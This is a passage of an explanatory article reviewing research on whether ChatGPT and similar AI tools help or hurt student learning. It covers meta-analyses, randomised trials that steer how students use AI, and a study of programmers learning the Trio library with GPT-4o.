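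In some studies ChatGPT only corrected students' grammar, while in others it guided them through a topic as a tutor would. A teacher can learn little about either use from an average of the two. In 20 of the 63 comparisons, the papers also barely described what the students without ChatGPT did.

The comparison group matters because students with ChatGPT may get help that the others don't. If a class that solves probability problems with ChatGPT learns more than a class that solves them with no help, a textbook with worked solutions might have done just as well. ChatGPT groups did better in 18 of the 19 comparisons where the groups got different kinds of teaching. Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a fairer test, in which students discussed an image-processing technique either with ChatGPT or with a teacher trained to teach through dialogue.

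The objection about tests is the most serious one for judging students' own reasoning. In a study by Moneus and Al-Wasy, one group of translation students used ChatGPT during the final test while the others translated by hand, so the ChatGPT group's scores reflected assisted performance. Seven of the 63 comparisons had this flaw, and another 14 did not measure learning directly, only things like motivation and confidence.

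Lawson and colleagues could confirm that the two groups had the same kind of teaching, the same practice for the test and the same study time in only six of the 63 comparisons. The ChatGPT group did significantly better on a genuine test of learning in 27 comparisons, and they could confirm that only one of those was fair. But most of the comparisons that failed this check did so because the papers left out details, and 43 of the 63 would pass if every unclear case was fair. So nobody can tell from these studies how large ChatGPT's benefit is, but the critics have not shown that it is zero or small.

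What counts as a fair comparison also depends on the question. Lawson and colleagues want to know whether ChatGPT adds anything beyond the teaching method it delivers, so they want, for example, both groups to get feedback. A head teacher whose students currently get no feedback on their homework may care more about whether ChatGPT improves on that, with the feedback counted as part of its benefit.

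### Fourteen trials with unaided tests

Contractor and Reyes looked at the head teacher's side of this question but were much stricter about tests. They looked for randomised experiments that compared students with AI to students without it and then tested everyone unaided. They left out studies with fewer than 50 people and studies of working professionals or general online participants. Fourteen studies qualified, not counting their own. The average gain was 0.19 SD (95 percent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29), a little over a quarter of Deng and colleagues' figure.

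This is a *random-effects mean*. A simpler method would assume that all the studies measure one true effect and differ only by chance. A random-effects mean assumes that the true effect itself varies from one setting to another, and estimates the centre of that spread. Each study's weight is

1 / (*s*² + *τ*²)

where *s* is the study's standard error (how imprecise it is) and *τ* is the standard deviation of the true effects across studies. Take a large study with a standard error of 0.05 and a small one with 0.20. If *τ* is zero, the large study counts 16 times as much. If *τ* is 0.2, it counts less than twice as much, because even a perfectly precise study tells us about only one setting.

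The confidence interval is for the average effect, so a school can't use it to predict its own result. If true effects varied around 0.19 with a standard deviation of 0.2, about one in six would be negative, even though the average is clearly positive.

Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results within each study before pooling, so that each study counted once. That is reasonable, but it hides differences between results from the same study. In the Turkish trial, GPT Base lowered exam scores by 0.19 SD and GPT Tutor left them unchanged, so the study counts as a loss of roughly 0.1 SD, which matches neither chatbot's effect. In a study of engineering students, AI raised scores by 0.86 SD with guidance and by 0.09 SD without it.

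Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) taught programming to 69 children aged 10 to 17 over ten sessions. Children with an AI code generator did 1.67 SD better than those without it while they were using it, but no better on an unaided test straight afterwards. They may have been somewhat ahead on one kind of task a week later. Fischer and colleagues (2025) gave students in Berlin an AI tutor to use while reading economics texts. Students who had it from the start scored 0.34 SD higher than those with only the text. Students who had to read alone for ten minutes first gained 0.13 SD, which could have been chance. This result doesn't fit the idea that people learn more from AI after trying on their own, although reading for ten minutes is not the same as attempting a problem.

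The 0.19 SD average may be too high, for two reasons. First, every gain of 0.4 SD or more came from a study with fewer than 200 students, while effects in the four studies with more than 500 ranged from a loss of 0.19 SD to a gain of 0.26 SD. Small studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. Second, the selection rules exclude some of the clearest losses. They leave out Kreijkes and colleagues' study of English teenagers because its comparison group took notes, and Liu and colleagues' experiments on persistence because they recruited online. Barcaui's Brazilian trial, which found a loss of 0.68 SD, seems to meet the conditions but is not on the list. The rules also exclude some gains, including those among Kumar and colleagues' online participants, so it is hard to say how much a broader pool would change the average.

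### Steering people who have the same AI

A more useful comparison for teachers is between students who use the same AI in different ways. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly steered some learners towards a particular way of using it. Three were discussed earlier: the Turkish trial, the English trial in which some students had to take notes while using the chatbot, and Bassner and colleagues' trial of the tutor Iris in Munich. The others are reported in Hou and colleagues' *The role of instructional guidance in generative AI-assisted learning*, Gallegos's *Guidance Over Adoption*, and Franco, Irmert and Isaksson's *Does AI help or hurt learning?* (all 2026). The table shows effects on unaided tests in standard deviations. For Munich and Nottingham, the first column is the difference between Contractor and Reyes's figures for the two AI groups.

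| Experiment | How learners were steered | Compared with the same AI, unsteered | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues, engineering | Structured sequence of prompts | +0.78 | +0.86 |
| Gallegos, econometrics in Chile | Three emails of advice | +0.22 | no such group |
| Bastani and colleagues, Turkey | Tutor that withheld answers | +0.18 | −0.01 |
| Kreijkes and colleagues, England | Taking notes as well | +0.13 to +0.14 | no direct comparison |
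| Bassner and colleagues, Munich | Tutor that gave only hints | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Franco and colleagues, Nottingham | Short written guidance | −0.16 | −0.12 |

Hou and colleagues had 95 undergraduates review material on construction engineering, a subject none of them had studied. One group had only the lecture slides, a second could use an AI assistant as they liked, and a third used it with a framework for structuring their prompts. The third group's gain is by far the largest in the table, but with about 32 students per group, the true effect could plausibly be from about 0.35 to 1.4 SD. A fixed sequence of prompts may also help by leading students to the material that the test covers, as a good reading list could.

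Gallegos built a version of ChatGPT for about 300 students in a compulsory econometrics course at a Chilean university, using ten semesters of lecture notes, problem sets and exams. Every student could use it, but before the midterm a random third got messages encouraging them to try it. These students were more likely to use it than the others, but they scored only 0.05 SD higher on the midterm, a difference that could easily be chance.

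Before the final exam, Gallegos randomised the students again. Half got three emails that told them to have the assistant work step by step like a tutor, gave them prompts for generating practice questions and feedback, and urged them to check its answers. These students scored 0.22 SD higher on the exam, and about 78 percent of them passed, compared with 65 percent of the others. Business students, whose exam had two parts, improved on the written answers but not detectably on the multiple-choice questions. The true effect of the advice may be larger, because about a third of the students who weren't supposed to get it said they had seen it.

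Gallegos concludes that guidance matters more than access. This is supported by the finding that both sets of messages raised use of the assistant by about the same amount, but only the advice was followed by better scores. However, the midterm estimate was too imprecise to rule out a gain of 0.2 SD, so the trial doesn't show that the two kinds of message had different effects. The exams also differed, and students had more at stake in the final. An email telling students to do practice questions might also raise scores even if they did the questions without AI. J-PAL's *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning*, a post about the trial, warns that the results may not carry over to other subjects or students.

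Franco and colleagues' result shows why that warning is sensible. They gave 572 students at the University of Nottingham a 15-minute lesson in Esperanto, followed by about 20 minutes of practice questions. Some students could only browse the web, some could also use ChatGPT, and some had ChatGPT with brief written advice on using it to learn. Students given the advice pasted in fewer of the questions, but they did not score higher on the unaided exam that followed, and neither AI group differed reliably from the students without AI. With roughly 190 students per group, a benefit from advice as large as the one in Chile is unlikely here.

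The advice may have failed in Nottingham because the students had little time to act on it, whereas those in Chile had days to study for an exam that affected their progress towards a degree. Ordinary ChatGPT also did no measurable harm in Nottingham, as in Munich, so there was no measurable loss for steering to reverse. Of the six experiments, only Hou and colleagues' found that steered students clearly did better than a group without AI. Outside the six, Li, Liu and Ye's trial in Chinese analytics courses found the same with a much larger sample, so gains over no AI seem possible.

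### Programmers learning a new library

People at work also have to learn while getting something done. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, such as counting seconds on the screen while other functions run.

After a warm-up without AI, participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using the Trio library. Everyone got written instructions and examples, and a randomly chosen half also had a chat window with GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution on request. The researchers told everyone to finish as fast as they could and paid each a flat $150. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, in which they had to find errors in code, say what a piece of code does, and explain the ideas behind the library.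 The quiz didn't include writing code, because people can easily look up the wording of a command.

The AI group scored about four points lower out of 27, a loss of 0.74 SD, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 23rd. The sample was small, so the true loss could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD. The AI group was not significantly faster, and some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant. However, everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four people without AI did not.

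The gap was largest on the questions about finding errors. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned more. The result matters for AI safety as well as for training because, according to Anthropic's summary, people still need the skill to catch errors in AI output. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with newer coding agents, which need fewer questions from the user. Both researchers worked at or with Anthropic, which sells a competing AI model.

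Unlike the Turkish students, these programmers seem to have had some sense of the loss, since those without AI rated their own learning higher. Those without AI also found the tasks harder, so in this case difficulty did not lead people to think they were learning badly.

In Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35 percent of the people told not to use AI on the first recruitment site used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter instructions. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another site and checked screen recordings. Experiments that don't check whether participants used AI, including Barcaui's, may be comparing people who use AI with people who use it a little less.

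### Asking for explanations and asking for code

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted 24 people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| How people used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
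| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The people in the first three rows, who asked for explanations, averaged about 69 percent, and the others about 33 percent. The group without AI must have averaged roughly 66 percent, so those who asked for explanations seem to have learned about as much as those who had no AI. Having the AI write the code did not necessarily lower scores, since the two people in the first row began in almost the same way as the four who had the AI write everything, and differed mainly in asking about the code afterwards.

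If this pattern is causal, it supports using AI for explanations. But these people chose how to use the AI, as Liu and colleagues' participants did, so skill or motivation could explain much of the gap. Even if how people used the AI made no difference, the spread of scores on this quiz would produce a gap of about 33 points if the stronger half of the group all asked for explanations and the weaker half all delegated. That is nearly as large as the 36-point gap in the table. Real sorting is never that neat, so some of the gap may well come from how people used the AI, though the table can't show how much.

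Weak understanding can also lead to heavier use of AI. The people who kept asking the AI to fix their code had the lowest scores, but they may have asked for more fixes because they didn't understand the library and so got more errors. Shen and Tamkin cite an earlier study in which students with weaker coding skills were more likely to turn to AI.

The data from Liu and colleagues and from Strömberg and colleagues show a similar pattern, and Franco and colleagues found that students who copy-pasted heavily scored below the average of students without AI. The agreement among the four studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same kind of sorting could have affected all of them.

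Experiments that randomly steer people are a better test, and they find much smaller effects. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the gap between people who asked for explanations and people who delegated was about 1.7 SD. Apart from Hou and colleagues' study, no steering experiment in the table found an effect above 0.22 SD. The comparison is a little unfair because many people ignore advice, which dilutes the effect of giving it.

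In Franco and colleagues' trial, students who chose to paste more questions into ChatGPT tended to do worse. But when the researchers gave some students advice that reduced pasting, those students did no better on the exam. The advice may have changed too little, or students may have replaced pasting with something equally passive. It is also possible that the students who pasted the most would have done badly anyway.
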